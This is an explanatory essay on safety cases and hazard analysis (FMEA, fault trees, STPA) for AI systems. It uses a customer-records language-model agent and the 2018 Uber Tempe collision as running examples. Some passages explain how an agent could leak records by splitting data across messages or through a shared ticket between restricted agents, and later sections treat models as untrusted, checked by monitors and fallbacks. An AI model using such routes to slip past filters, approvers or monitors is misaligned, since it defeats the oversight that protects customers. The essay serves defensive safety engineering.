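# Safety assurance for AI systems whose safety properties are spread across several components

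## Safety properties that no single component owns

Safety assurance uses argument and evidence to show why a system is safe enough to use. The nuclear, railway and aviation industries have practised it for decades, and engineers now apply it to systems that contain artificial intelligence. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues at the University of York, 2025) describes these systems as typically combining large general-purpose models, other machine-learning components, ordinary software, hardware and human operators. For example, a company that uses a language model to work on customer accounts will usually also restrict which files the model can open, filter its output, and have staff approve the riskier steps. Keeping customers' records private depends on these parts working together, so testing only the model or only the filter cannot show that the records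 will stay private.

A distributed safety property is a safety requirement on the whole system that holds only through the joint behaviour of several components. By contrast, an engineer can find the weight of a machine by weighing its pieces and adding. Leveson and Thomas (2018) use this example in *STPA Handbook*, a manual for one method of analysing hazards, and list what must be true for the same procedure to work on any other property. The components must operate independently, behave the same alone as in the assembled system, and have no feedback loops or other indirect influences among them, and it must be enough to examine their interactions two at a time. Leveson and Thomas argue that these conditions held well enough for the electromechanical equipment of the past, but that safety in systems full of software often violates them.

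### Hazards, faults and failures

A component is a part of the system with its own inputs and outputs. It may be a model, ordinary software, hardware or a person with a defined role. A component can contain other components. For example, a camera-based detector is a component of a car, and the neural network in it is a component of the detector. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, by Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, treats every component as a system in its own right, down to the level where the analyst no longer needs to look inside.

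A hazard is a state of the system that, in some conditions of its surroundings, leads to harm. Harm includes more than injury, and Leveson and Thomas count a leak of sensitive information among the losses an analysis can aim to prevent. They separate the hazard from the harm because engineers control only the hazard. At a nuclear plant, the hazard is the release of radioactive material, but whether anyone dies of it also depends on the wind and the distance to the nearest city. A hazard also describes the whole system. For example, "the vehicle does not keep a safe distance from obstacles" is a hazard, and brake failure is a possible cause of it. Negating the hazard gives the safety requirement that the vehicle must keep a safe distance from obstacles.

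A fault is a defect or wrong state inside a component. A failure occurs when a component or the system does not do what its role requires. A fault can exist for years without causing a failure. For example, an output filter that lacks a rule for passport numbers has a fault from the day someone writes it, but it fails only when a passport number first goes through. A component's failure also need not become a system failure if another component catches it. Avižienis and colleagues add that a service can fail either by departing from its specification or by following a specification that never properly described what the system was for.

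### Two running examples

In the vehicle example, an automated vehicle must not hit a pedestrian. The hazard is that the vehicle is heading towards a person too fast to stop in time. In the records example, a company uses a language-model agent to answer support requests. The agent is a language model that acts through software tools, such as a database query or an e-mail client, and it must not leak customer records. The hazard is that a record becomes accessible to someone with no right to it.

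| Example | Component | What it contributes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Vehicle | Camera detector | Recognises people by their appearance |
| Vehicle | Lidar detector | Measures shape and distance with laser pulses, in the dark too |
| Vehicle | Radar detector | Measures distance and speed by radio, in fog too |
| Vehicle | Sensor fusion | Merges the three detectors' reports into one list of objects |
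| Vehicle | Planner | Predicts where each object will go and chooses a path and speed |
| Vehicle | Emergency braking | Brakes hard when a collision is close, whatever the planner has chosen |
| Records | Model | Chooses what to read and write; its training makes it decline improper requests |
| Records | Tool permissions | Limit which records the model can open and where it can send data |
| Records | Output filter | Blocks outgoing messages that contain customer data |
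| Records | Activity monitor | Watches the agent's sequence of actions and raises an alarm |
| Records | Human approver | Reviews risky steps and can refuse them |

### The form of a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. Habli and colleagues trace the practice to the British nuclear industry, which adopted it in 1965 in response to the Windscale reactor fire of 1957. The offshore oil and rail industries followed after their own disasters in the late 1980s. The regulator sets the goal, and the company that builds and runs the system has to show how the system meets it.

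In the records example, the top claim might be that the agent, when answering support e-mail for this company, never discloses a customer's record to anyone without a right to see it. The claim covers only this use and setting, so the same agent with a web browser added would need a new argument. The top claim is supported by narrower claims that the permissions let the agent open only the account of the customer who wrote in, that the filter stops messages carrying anyone else's data, and that an approver sees every attachment before it is sent. Each of these rests on evidence, such as an access test, a trial of the filter on planted leaks, or a record of the approver's decisions. The argument is the reasoning that connects the claims and evidence, including assumptions such as that the agent can send information out only by e-mail. Such arguments are usually diagrammed in Goal Structuring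 Notation, which represents claims as "goals", reasoning steps as "strategies" and references to evidence as "solutions". The SCSC's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021) states explicitly that drawing an argument this way does not make it true.

For a distributed property, the hard part is getting from the narrower claims to the top one. Someone has to explain why these three claims are enough together, and no component's test report covers that. Authors can also pass over this step quickly. Habli and colleagues favour safety cases but acknowledge that they can become mere paperwork, as the official review of the 2006 loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft showed. They also report critics' complaint that there is no robust evidence for safety cases as a way of regulating.

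### A chain, a set of backups, or an interaction

What the upward step needs depends on how the property is spread over the components.

Sometimes every component must work. Leave emergency braking aside for a moment, and stopping for a pedestrian takes a chain: sensor fusion must report the person, the planner must decide to slow down, and the ordinary brakes must respond. If any link fails, the car does not stop. Here evidence about single components goes a long way, because the probability that the chain fails is never more than the sum of the probabilities that its links fail:

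P(chain fails) ≤ p₁ + p₂ + p₃

If each of the three links fails in one encounter out of 10,000, the chain fails in at most three out of 10,000, whether or not the failures tend to coincide. This calculation requires failure rates measured on the inputs each link receives in operation. Testing the planner on hand-corrected lists of objects doesn't give its failure rate on the lists that fusion produces, with their flicker and gaps.

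Sometimes any one of several components is enough, which engineers call redundancy. Suppose the agent in the records example is about to e-mail a customer's file to the wrong person. The output filter can block the message, or the human approver can refuse it. Suppose also that in separate trials each of them misses one such leak in 100. The leak gets out when both miss it:

P(both miss) = P(filter misses) × P(approver misses, given that the filter missed)

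If the filter and the approver fail independently, the chance that both fail is one in 10,000. If the approver has come to trust whatever the filter lets through, the approver's chance of failing on those messages rises towards 1, and the chance that both fail rises towards one in 100. Separate trials of the two components are consistent with either figure. Showing that the redundancy works therefore requires evidence of how the approver performs on messages that got past the filter. It also requires evidence of whether the two share a weakness that could lead to a common-cause failure, in which a single cause makes both fail.

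Whether a design counts as a chain or as redundancy depends on the requirement as well as the wiring. If fusion accepts a report from any one detector, then camera, lidar and radar back each other up against missing a pedestrian. But they form a chain when the requirement is to avoid braking on a motorway for an obstacle that isn't there, since a false report from any one detector is enough to stop the car.

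In the remaining cases, the property depends on how components interact, and the system fails even though no component has. Suppose the filter must block any message that contains both a customer's name and an account number, and the approver must refuse any message that identifies an account holder. The agent sends the name in one message and the account number in another an hour later. The filter correctly passes both messages, and each looks harmless to the approver, but the recipient now has both the name and the account number.

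This pattern is well known in conventional engineering. Leveson and Thomas describe the loss of the Mars Polar Lander, a spacecraft whose software had to shut down the descent engines on touchdown. Sensors in the landing legs reported touchdown, but they also gave false signals when the legs unfolded. This was expected behaviour for such sensors, but nobody had included it in the software's requirements. The software treated a false signal as touchdown and shut down the engines 40 metres above the surface.

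One can object that the specification failed in these cases. Gleirscher and Kugele (2019), in *Assurance of System Safety*, a survey of safety designs and arguments, discuss this with their own example of a warehouse robot that kills someone because it has no function for stopping early when an obstacle moves. They concede that whether this is a death without a component failure depends on whether a missing feature counts as a fault. Under the broader definition of failure that Avižienis and colleagues use, the filter's service failed too. The choice of definition makes little difference to the person judging the safety case. The filter passes a test against its written requirement under either definition, and failure rates don't help because the tests record no failures. The evidence has to come from analysing what passes between components and from testing the assembled system in the situations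 that the analysis identifies.

Real accidents tend to mix these forms. The vehicle example resembles the death of Elaine Herzberg, whom an Uber test vehicle struck on 18 March 2018 as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board investigated, and its *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* describes a modified Volvo under computer control on a dry road with street lighting. The vehicle fused radar, lidar and camera data (KPBS, 2019). Bus & Motorcoach News' *Plenty of blame for pedestrian fatality involving experimental autonomous vehicle* reports the investigators' findings that the system detected her 5.6 seconds before impact and tracked her until the crash, but never classified her correctly or predicted her path. Its label for her kept changing, and Smart Cities Dive reports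 that it recognised an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. By design, the braking system did not handle a collision that close. Volvo's own automatic emergency braking was inactive while the computer drove.

That left the safety driver, who was watching a video on a phone, according to Fortune (2019). Less than five months earlier, Uber had cut its test crews to a single safety driver. The human backup failed and the classifier made mistakes, but the sensors detected the pedestrian early and the brakes operated within their design. This vehicle would have passed a bench test that checked only whether the sensors could detect a person five seconds ahead. Uber later told investigators that its revised software would have started braking more than four seconds before impact.

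### What changes when components are learned

Machine learning makes all three kinds of evidence harder to get, beginning with the specification. Nobody can define a pedestrian in pixel values, so engineers use a collection of labelled images in place of a definition, and the requirement becomes a rate. Habli and colleagues describe a neural network on a satellite that looks for wildfires, as part of a service that must identify 95% of the active fires its instrument captures in the area of interest. This requirement is clear, but it does not specify the correct result for any particular image. It also does not identify which fires make up the missed 5% (small ones, perhaps, or fires under cloud), which an engineer would need to know to cover them with a second component.

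A rate also applies only to the conditions in which it was measured. A pedestrian detector may do worse with a new camera lens, in snow, or near a kind of scooter missing from its training images, even if its code has not changed. Retraining a model to fix one weakness can also change its behaviour elsewhere, including on cases that another component relied on it to handle. Leveson and Thomas's condition that a component behave the same alone as in the whole system is especially doubtful for an agent, because its model reads whatever its tools return and so gets part of its input from the rest of the system.

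Some faults involve no broken part. Gleirscher and Kugele follow the usual division between random faults, which come from ageing, wear or radiation, and systematic faults, which come from mistakes in specification, design or implementation. Failure-rate calculations were developed for random faults. When a network mistakes a woman with a bicycle for something else, no part has worn out and nobody can point to a wrong line of code, since the defect lies in numerical weights that work well on other images. It resembles a systematic fault in that the same image will generally produce the same mistake. The mistake can also be very hard to notice, because a wrong label looks just like a right one, while a physical fault such as a leaking brake line causes a loss of pressure. Habli and colleagues point out that a running system usually has no ground truth, meaning no independently known right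 answer, against which to check an image classifier.

The US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) finds that image-recognition research has concentrated on individual components rather than combined systems, and cites an accuracy of 97.0 percent for the best vision algorithm of the time. That figure is not enough to determine whether a 3 percent error rate is tolerable in the vehicle example. The errors might fall on scattered single frames or on forty consecutive frames of the same person, and radar might or might not detect the people the camera misses. The National Academies therefore call for moving away from judging algorithms in isolation.

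### The order of the work

Anyone building or judging a safety case for such a system starts by identifying the hazards, especially those that arise between components, because tests don't cover hazards that nobody has thought of. The next step is to decide how much of the safety should depend on the model and how much on the parts around it. Engineers can then divide the system's safety requirement among the components, often through contracts that state what each component assumes and what it guarantees. Where components back each other up, the engineers estimate how often they fail together.

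A running system has to detect faults, which it can do by comparing its components with one another. Where several language-model agents work together, tracing a failure to its origin is a separate task. The system also has to act on a fault before harm occurs, for instance by switching to a fallback, a simpler and better-assured behaviour. The safety argument builds on these measures, commonly as a modular safety case that joins separate arguments for separate components. Some components will come from other organisations, and the integrator, the organisation that builds the whole system, must then argue from whatever the supplier discloses. Someone then has to review the argument and recognise when a change to the system or its surroundings has made it invalid.

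## Finding hazards that arise between components

Suppose the company in the records example splits its agent in two as a precaution. One agent can open customer records but can't send anything outside the company, and the other can send e-mail but can't open records. A tester who examines either agent alone will correctly report that it can't leak a record. But if both agents work on the same support desk and share notes on a ticket, the first can copy a record into the ticket and the second can e-mail it to an outsider.

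Security engineers have known about combinations like this for decades. *Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) gives a compact formal version for AI agents that shows what information a component test leaves out.

### Two safe agents that are unsafe together

In Spera's framework, a capability is anything a system can do, such as querying a database or writing text. A rule has a set of preconditions and a set of results, and it fires only when all its preconditions are present. The closure of a set of capabilities A, written cl(A), is everything that A makes possible. The analyst computes it by starting with A, firing every rule that can fire, adding the results, and repeating until nothing new appears. The analyst also names forbidden capabilities, and a set is safe if its closure contains none of them.

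The theorem is that two sets can each be safe while their union is unsafe. Three capabilities are enough to prove it. Call them u₁, u₂ and f, let f be forbidden, and let the only rule be that u₁ and u₂ together produce f. Then:

cl({u₁}) = {u₁}

cl({u₂}) = {u₂}

cl({u₁, u₂}) = {u₁, u₂, f}

Here u₁ is opening customer records, u₂ is sending mail outside the company, and f is a record reaching an outsider. If every rule had a single precondition, this couldn't happen, because the two agents together could reach only what one or the other could reach alone.

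A more realistic rule for the split agent adds a third precondition, that text can pass between the two agents through the ticket. The leak requires all three capabilities, and any two are safe together, so testing in pairs would miss it too. The split agent therefore fails one of Leveson and Thomas's conditions for analysing a system piece by piece, which is that examining interactions two at a time is enough.

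Spera calls such a trio a minimal unsafe set, meaning an unsafe set that becomes safe if any one member is removed. He proves that a group of individually safe agents is unsafe exactly when their pooled capabilities contain a minimal unsafe set. A designer can therefore remove this hazard by closing the ticket channel, without otherwise changing either agent.

Checking a whole system this way is quick, since the time to compute a closure grows in proportion to the size of the rule list. (Spera also states that deciding whether a given set is minimal unsafe is coNP-complete, which would put it among problems with no known fast solution. That looks like a mistake, because computing one closure for the set and one for each version with a member removed settles the question. Listing all the minimal unsafe sets may still take very long, because there can be exponentially many.) Writing the rules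 is harder than checking them. If nobody at the company has thought of the ticket as a channel, the rule won't be on the list and the system will pass the check.

Spera also measured how common joint preconditions are. Of 900 recorded sequences of tool use from two public benchmarks, 42.6% contained at least one (95% confidence interval 39.4% to 45.8%). The rate was 47.4% in one benchmark and 36.5% in the other. These figures measure dependency, not harm. For example, a travel agent that needs both a price and a visa check before it books a flight has a harmless joint precondition. In the benchmark with the higher rate, an automatic rule identified the dependencies, and human annotators checked a tenth of the sequences. Results for two more datasets, which would provide independent labels for comparison, were still pending.

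Spera says the mathematics isn't new and points to the same effect in older work on logic programming and models of concurrent processes. He has a provisional patent on the method. His broader conclusion is that validating components individually gives no formal guarantee that the system is safe. This holds only if the checks ignore how the components affect each other. Contracts that rule out the missing preconditions can restore the guarantee.

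### The Tempe collision, second by second

Spera's framework cannot represent protections. It assumes that adding a capability never takes another one away, so every subset of a safe set of capabilities is also safe. But in a real system, removing the output filter from a safe agent may make it unsafe. The Uber test vehicle that killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe was also operating without a protection that its manufacturer had built in.

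The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the last six seconds from the vehicle's data and a camera that filmed the operator. The car was travelling at about 44 mph (71 km/h).

| Seconds before impact | What happened |
| --- | --- |
| 6.0 | The operator looks down towards the centre console |
| 5.6 | Radar detects Herzberg; the software labels her a vehicle that is not in the car's path |
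| 5.2 | Lidar detects an unknown object; the software predicts that it will stay still |
| 4.2 | The label changes to vehicle, still predicted to stay still |
| 3.9 | The label holds, and the software predicts travel along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | The label alternates between vehicle and unknown object |
| 2.6 | The label changes to bicycle, predicted to stay still |
| 2.5 | The label holds, and the software predicts travel along the next lane |
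| 1.5 | The label changes to unknown object, partly in the car's lane; the software plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | The label changes to bicycle, fully in the car's path; steering around it is no longer possible, and a one-second wait begins |
| About 1 | The operator looks up |
| 0.2 | The wait ends; the software plans a gradual slowdown and sounds an alert |
| 0.02 | The operator takes the wheel, at 39 mph |

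Whenever the software changed an object's label, it discarded the earlier positions it needed to predict the object's movement. Without these it couldn't tell that Herzberg was walking across the road, so it predicted that she would stay where she was. When a label lasted a little longer, it predicted that she would travel along the neighbouring lane, as a car or bicycle would. The software also didn't assign people outside a crosswalk the goal of crossing the road. It could infer from someone's movement that they were crossing, but only while it kept labelling them as a pedestrian, and it never gave Herzberg that label.

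Uber had deliberately programmed the one-second wait for any situation that needed braking harder than 7 m/s², about 70 percent of the acceleration of gravity, because it worried that false alarms would cause needless violent manoeuvres. The wait gave the software time to check the danger and the operator time to take over, but the system didn't alert the operator when the wait began. Afterwards, the software would brake hard only if this could still prevent the collision. By then hard braking couldn't prevent it, so the software planned a gentle slowdown instead.

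This design depended on the operator watching the road, but she had looked towards the console for 34 percent of the time the car was moving. The NTSB estimates that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and react in time to prevent the crash.

The two companies gave technical reasons for switching off Volvo's collision warning and emergency braking while Uber's system drove. Both sets of radars used the same frequencies and could misread each other's signals, and the brake module could not resolve two conflicting braking commands. The engineers had found a hazard between components and dealt with it by switching one off. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movement with its system active. The car avoided her in 17 and slowed below 10 mph before impact in the other three. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, so the real system might have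 done worse. After the crash, Uber moved its radars to another frequency and agreed with Volvo on which braking command should take priority, and the two systems then ran together.

The driving system reported no sensor or system failure during the trip. Its inability to recognise a pedestrian was a weakness in one component, but the discarded position history, the delay without a warning to the operator and the disabled Volvo emergency braking all made it more dangerous. The NTSB named the operator's inattention as the probable cause and Uber's inadequate risk assessment as a contributing factor. Uber already had much of the information an analyst would have needed. It trained its operators to expect jaywalkers, and its fleet had driven that route about 50,000 times.

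### Drawing the boundary

An analyst has to decide what counts as the system before looking for its hazards. Gleirscher and Kugele note that the meaning of a safety property depends on this perimeter, and that for hazard analysis it usually encloses the whole system. Analysts can still disagree about what the whole system includes.

If an analyst in Tempe had drawn the boundary around only the driving software, the operator would have been part of the surroundings, and "the operator will intervene" would have been an assumption. If the boundary also includes the operator and her supervisors, the analyst has to ask how the company knows that operators watch the road. Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber identified 18 operators who broke its rule against using phones, even though supervisors rarely reviewed videos of operators. The NTSB found no sign that anyone had reviewed footage of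 the operator involved in the crash.

In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) define an AI system very broadly, including data collection, user interfaces, procurement, review processes and the incentives of the people involved. They give the example of Boeing, which argued to regulators that a subsystem's success in a military tanker was sufficient evidence for using it in the 737 MAX. The airliner's version differed in important ways that nobody had explained to the pilots, and fatal accidents followed. Assessing the subsystem alone would have missed the differences that mattered.

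Nobody can analyse everything inside a very wide boundary. A workable compromise is to include whatever the integrator can change and whose behaviour the safety argument relies on. Everything else becomes a written assumption that a named person checks. In the records example, the boundary then includes the ticket system, the mail server, the directory that links e-mail addresses to accounts, and the staff who set the permissions, but not the customer who receives the message. The choice of boundary sometimes determines whether a safety case is feasible, as it did in the RobotCorp trial of an AI component from an outside supplier.

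### Working upwards from single failures

In failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), the analyst lists each component and the ways it could fail. Each failure mode gets a row in a table, with its effect on the rest of the system and how someone would notice it. Many teams also score each row for severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection so they can address the worst first.

In the records example, one row might list the output filter's inability to read text inside images. The effect is that a scanned account statement reaches the approver without a warning, and the company could detect the fault by planting such scans as a test. Another row might list the activity monitor's failure to raise an alarm when the agent looks up hundreds of accounts in a minute. The method is useful here because it makes the team consider every component, including the dull ones, and each row leads directly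 to a test or a repair.

Failure modes are harder to list for learned components. "Stuck open" and "stuck closed" cover many of a valve's failures, but a pedestrian detector can produce wrong labels in more ways than anyone can list, and the pattern of errors matters as well as the individual errors. An analyst looking at Uber's detector would probably have written "gives the wrong label". The more important failure mode was that the label kept changing, which was serious only because another part of the software discarded an object's earlier positions each time its label changed. The analyst would have needed to know the design of that other component to record the failure mode and its effect properly.

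Each row of an FMEA also starts with a failure, usually of a single component. The method misses the leak in which the agent splits a customer's name and account number between two messages, because no component fails.

### Working downwards with a fault tree

A fault tree starts from the outcome the analyst wants to prevent and works back to its causes. An AND gate means that all the causes below it must occur, and an OR gate means that any one of them is enough. The causes that the analyst doesn't break down further are called basic events.

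Suppose the event being analysed is "the agent e-mails a customer's record to the wrong person", and an approver reviews every message containing account data. For the event to occur, four things must all happen, so they sit under an AND gate. Each can be caused by its own fault, marked with a letter below, or by the same wrong entry in the customer directory, marked d. For example, a clerk may have mistyped a customer's e-mail address as that of a stranger, who now writes in.

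| What the leak requires | Own fault | Effect of the wrong directory entry (d) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The permissions open the wrong account | p: an administrator misconfigured them | The directory links the stranger's address to the account |
| The model puts the record in its reply | m: the model confuses two customers | The model answers what looks like a proper request |
| The filter passes the reply | f: the filter misses the data | The filter looks up the account's owner in the directory and finds a match |
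| The approver releases the reply | h: the approver doesn't read it | The review screen shows the customer's name beside the stranger's address |

The tree as a formula is:

leak = (p or d) and (m or d) and (f or d) and (h or d)

This simplifies to:

leak = d or (p and m and f and h)

The two parts of the simplified formula are the tree's minimal cut sets. A minimal cut set is a group of basic events that is enough to cause the top event, but would not be enough if any one of them were removed. One cut set here contains four faults that look independent. The other contains only d, so a design that appears to have four barriers can fail because of a typing error. If p, m, f and h are independent and each occurs for one message in 100, all four occur together for one message in 100 million. If one message in 10,000 comes from an address with a wrong directory entry, that entry accounts for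 practically all of the risk, and improving the filter barely reduces it.

If the filter confirmed ownership another way, such as by sending a code to the phone number on the original contract, a wrong directory entry would no longer defeat it. The cut set {d} would become {d, f}, so a leak would need a second fault. Fault trees are very good at exposing a shared dependency like this one, but only if someone has included it in the tree. Spera's minimal unsafe sets have the same mathematical form as cut sets, with capabilities in place of faults.

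Kroll and colleagues criticise the common practice of multiplying low failure probabilities for individual components, often asserted by the manufacturer, and then ignoring the risk because the product is tiny. The Tempe collision shows one way the product can mislead. A simple fault tree for the collision would put "the software doesn't brake" and "the operator doesn't brake" under an AND gate. But the NTSB cites research showing that people get worse at noticing a system's failures when those failures are rare. Making the software more reliable lowers the first probability but can raise the second, and an ordinary fault tree doesn't represent this dependence.

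Ordinary fault trees also leave out order and duration, so they can't easily express a one-second wait or a label that changes too often. An analyst who has already thought of the leak in two messages can draw it as an AND gate over two harmless events. But building the tree does little to help an analyst think of the leak, because analysts usually ask at each gate what has to go wrong.

### Working through the control loops

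System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), the method in Leveson and Thomas's handbook, is based on the idea that accidents result from inadequate control, whether or not a component fails. *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (2026) applies STPA to a robot for breast imaging and explains that the method was chosen to find unsafe interactions between components that function correctly.

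The analyst first names the losses to avoid and the hazards that could lead to them. Negating each hazard gives a safety requirement, which STPA calls a constraint. The analyst then draws the control structure, in which a controller issues control actions to a controlled process and receives feedback about it. The controller may be a person, a program or a language model, and it acts on its picture of the process, which may be out of date or wrong.

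The third step is to look for unsafe control actions. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) lists four possibilities to check for each control action: its absence causes a hazard, its presence causes a hazard, it comes at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or it lasts for the wrong length of time. In the final step, the analyst works out scenarios that explain why each unsafe action might happen.

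In the records example, one control loop consists of the human approver, who is the controller, and the agent's outgoing mail, which is the controlled process. The control action is to hold a message back. The feedback is a screen that shows the message waiting for review. The four possibilities give entries such as these:

| How the action goes wrong | Unsafe control action |
| --- | --- |
| Absent | The approver doesn't hold a message containing an account number when the recipient already has the customer's name |
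| Present | The approver holds a warning to a customer that a stranger has access to their account |
| Wrong time | The approver holds a message after the mail server has already sent it |
| Wrong duration | The approver pauses all mail after an alarm, then ends the pause before anyone has corrected the permissions |

The first entry is the leak split across two messages. The next step is to ask why a competent approver would let the second message go. The screen shows one message at a time, so the approver can't see what the recipient received an hour ago. The screen may also mark the message as having passed the filter, which the approver could take as a sign that it is safe. Neither the filter nor the approver is faulty, but the system lacks feedback about earlier messages. The screen must therefore show everything the agent has recently sent to that recipient, and the filter must check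 those messages together.

The other entries lead to different repairs. The entry about the late hold suggests that the mail server should wait for a release before sending anything. The entry about the blocked warning shows that stopping a message isn't always safe. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) explains that designers may respond to a scenario by changing a controller or adding a new one, and that they then repeat the analysis on the modified structure. Repeating it could reveal, for example, that an automatic hold can block a warning that a customer needs.

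STPA would also have raised useful questions about Uber's car. The software withholds a control action, hard braking, for one second. If it waits because the operator is expected to brake, the analyst has to ask what feedback the operator receives, and there is none until the second is over. But this problem is easier to see after the crash, and a team using STPA beforehand might not have stopped at that entry among hundreds of others.

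STPA has gaps too. It provides no probabilities, so it can't establish whether the directory error or the careless approver matters more. It also depends on the diagram. If nobody draws the shared ticket between the two agents, nobody will ask what passes through it. And it treats a model as a box with inputs and outputs, so an analyst can ask what happens when the detector changes its label, but needs tests of the detector to learn when the label will change.

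These differences make the methods work well together. An analyst can use STPA to find the scenario with the missing message history, then put its causes into a fault tree to look for shared dependencies, and use FMEA to check that no component was overlooked.

### Trials of STPA on AI systems

In *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*, Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026) studied an agent similar to the one in the records example. It resolves calendar conflicts and has tools for listing events, updating events and sending e-mail. In their example, a user books treatment for a sexually transmitted disease at the time of a work meeting. The agent moves the meeting and reveals the appointment in its e-mail to colleagues. Listing events and sending e-mail are both ordinary parts of its job, and the harm arises when private information passes from the calendar into the e-mail.

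Doshi and colleagues listed the people the agent affects, what each values, and the losses that would result if the agent ignored those values. From these they derived two requirements: messages must leave out private information unless the user authorises it, and the agent must promptly tell every attendee about a change. They then rewrote the requirements as rules about which data may reach which tool and which tool call must follow another. A program outside the agent would enforce these rules, so they wouldn't depend on the model's compliance.

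To test the idea, they described the tools and rules in Alloy, a modelling language whose analyser searches every sequence of steps up to a chosen length. Without the rules, the analyser quickly found sequences in which private data reached an external e-mail. With the rules and the required user confirmations, it found none, and the agent could still reschedule a meeting and notify people. This result applies only to the formal model, and only to sequences up to the chosen length. It also assumes that the data is labelled correctly, so an event title marked "public" by mistake would still get through. They had planned, but not yet built, the program that would enforce the rules on a real agent.

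The trial is better evidence that a known hazard can be turned into an enforceable rule than that STPA can discover hazards. Doshi and colleagues started with the leaked appointment as their motivating example, and the steps they describe go from losses to requirements without examining control loops or the four ways an action can be unsafe.

Mylius applied all four stages to a published outline of a safety case for an AI agent inside a company, and concluded that STPA can identify causes that unstructured analysis may miss. A worked example can't show how often unstructured analysis would miss them. Even a modest improvement over current practice would be worthwhile, however, because Mylius observes that the safety frameworks of frontier AI developers mention workshops and expert discussions but describe no systematic way of identifying hazards.

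*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) notes that an AI can operate exactly as its developers trained it and still lead to a hazard. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) works through one such hazard, in which a model's capabilities exceed those its safeguards were calibrated for. The resulting constraint is that the system must detect the mismatch and then either upgrade the safeguards or restrict the model. In the records example, a company could create this hazard by installing a better model and keeping the old filter. The new model might paraphrase customer data in ways the filter has not encountered, even though both components would still pass their earlier tests.

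The amount of work is a real objection to STPA, because every controller has several actions, every action has at least four entries to consider, and each entry can have many scenarios behind it. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025) proposes using language models for some of the repetitive parts and software to trace each requirement back to a hazard and a loss. But the analysis would then depend on another AI system, whose mistakes could leave a hazard off the list.

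*Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to a language-model tool that itself performs STPA. The controllers include the model, the software that validates its output and the engineer on call. The hazards include a model call that nobody logs, a report that is e-mailed with validation errors unresolved, and a tampered system description that steers the result. The researchers derived 21 principles for the tool's analysis and eight for the machinery around it, and tied each to the specific place in the code that enforces it. This detail is useful, but the number of principles doesn't indicate how many hazards the analysis missed.

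Mylius cites some evidence from outside AI safety about the effort and benefits of STPA. In a pilot study at Google, two engineers spent five months, part-time, applying it to the reliability of a service. According to the study, an analysis at the design stage would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. A stronger test for AI systems would be to give separate teams the same agent, have only some of them use STPA, and compare their lists of hazards with the incidents that occur once the agent is in use.

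## Deciding how much safety rests on the model and how much on the parts around it

Suppose the analysts in the records example find that the agent might send one customer's account details to another. The company could train the model never to do this and rely on the training, or it could restrict the database so that the model can open only the account of the customer who wrote in. The restriction blocks this leak whatever the model tries to do. To rely on training, the company needs evidence about the model's behaviour on every kind of message it might receive, while to rely on the restriction, it needs evidence that the restriction works and that the model can't get around it.

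In *Safe AI vs Safe use of AI*, Winther and Fredriksen (2025) call the two approaches "safe AI", where the model itself meets the safety requirement, and "safe use of AI", where the system meets it and may require very little of the model.

The choice has a large effect on the amount of testing. Suppose the company sends a million messages a year and will accept one leak a year. If a model handles n realistic test messages without a leak, the company can be 95% confident that its leak rate is below about 3/n. Showing a rate of one in a million this way takes three million clean test messages. If a filter stops 999 of every 1,000 leaks, the model's own rate can be as high as one in 1,000, and 3,000 clean messages are enough. Another 3,000 planted leaks, all caught, would support the figure for the filter, provided they resemble the leaks the model would really produce. (With two estimates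 that could each be wrong, the combined confidence is at least 90% rather than 95%.)

### Treating the model as untrusted

Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, want developers to pursue safe use and to "stop trying to align AI models", that is, to stop trying to make models behave as their developers intend. They argue that testing alone can't assure a critical system, because engineers also need to know how it works, how it fails and why it has the properties they require. Engineers can know this about conventional software but not about a large neural network, so Bloomfield and Rushby would treat the model as an untrusted black box and have other components check it while the system runs. They consider aligning opaque models intractable, but think building a system that contains the models' mistakes is difficult but tractable.

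Winther and Fredriksen illustrate the idea with a car. AI can control its cruising speed and warn of vehicles in the blind spot, while simple rules acting on lidar or radar measurements prevent collisions. If the AI misjudges a gap, the collision rules take over. The AI's mistakes then make the car brake more often than it should, which makes it less reliable but not unsafe. The safety argument only has to show that the AI can't interfere with the collision rules.

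Some systems have no separate safety function, and a monitor has to switch control from the AI to an older, conventional controller. Winther and Fredriksen list three claims the safety argument must then prove: the monitor detects trouble and switches before the system becomes unsafe, the older controller can keep the system safe from that point, and neither the AI nor the monitor can make the older controller fail. These claims don't depend on how good the AI is, but they do depend on how fast the system changes, because the switch must be complete before the system becomes unsafe.

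### From perception to nearly everything

Bloomfield and Rushby's longer report, *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (2024), applies this view to systems ranging from autonomous vehicles to general-purpose language models. In the 2025 paper, they order such systems by how much of each is AI.

Some systems, such as self-driving cars, use AI only for perception. They still contain plenty of conventional engineering, and Bloomfield and Rushby think the usual assurance principles apply almost unchanged, with guards around the learned parts. Other systems give AI a larger role but use it for one defined purpose, such as logistics. Analysts can use that purpose to work out which harms to look for and how dependable the system has to be.

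Systems in the next group are little more than a wrapper around a language model. Their designers often put the protections inside the model, through training or written instructions. Bloomfield and Rushby expect such protections to be imperfect because the model has a huge number of rare defects. At the far end, a general-purpose model with a prompt and some tools does whatever a person at a computer could do. A correct result is hard even to define for such a system, and the system can cause harm without failing, for instance by helping someone find weaknesses in other people's software.

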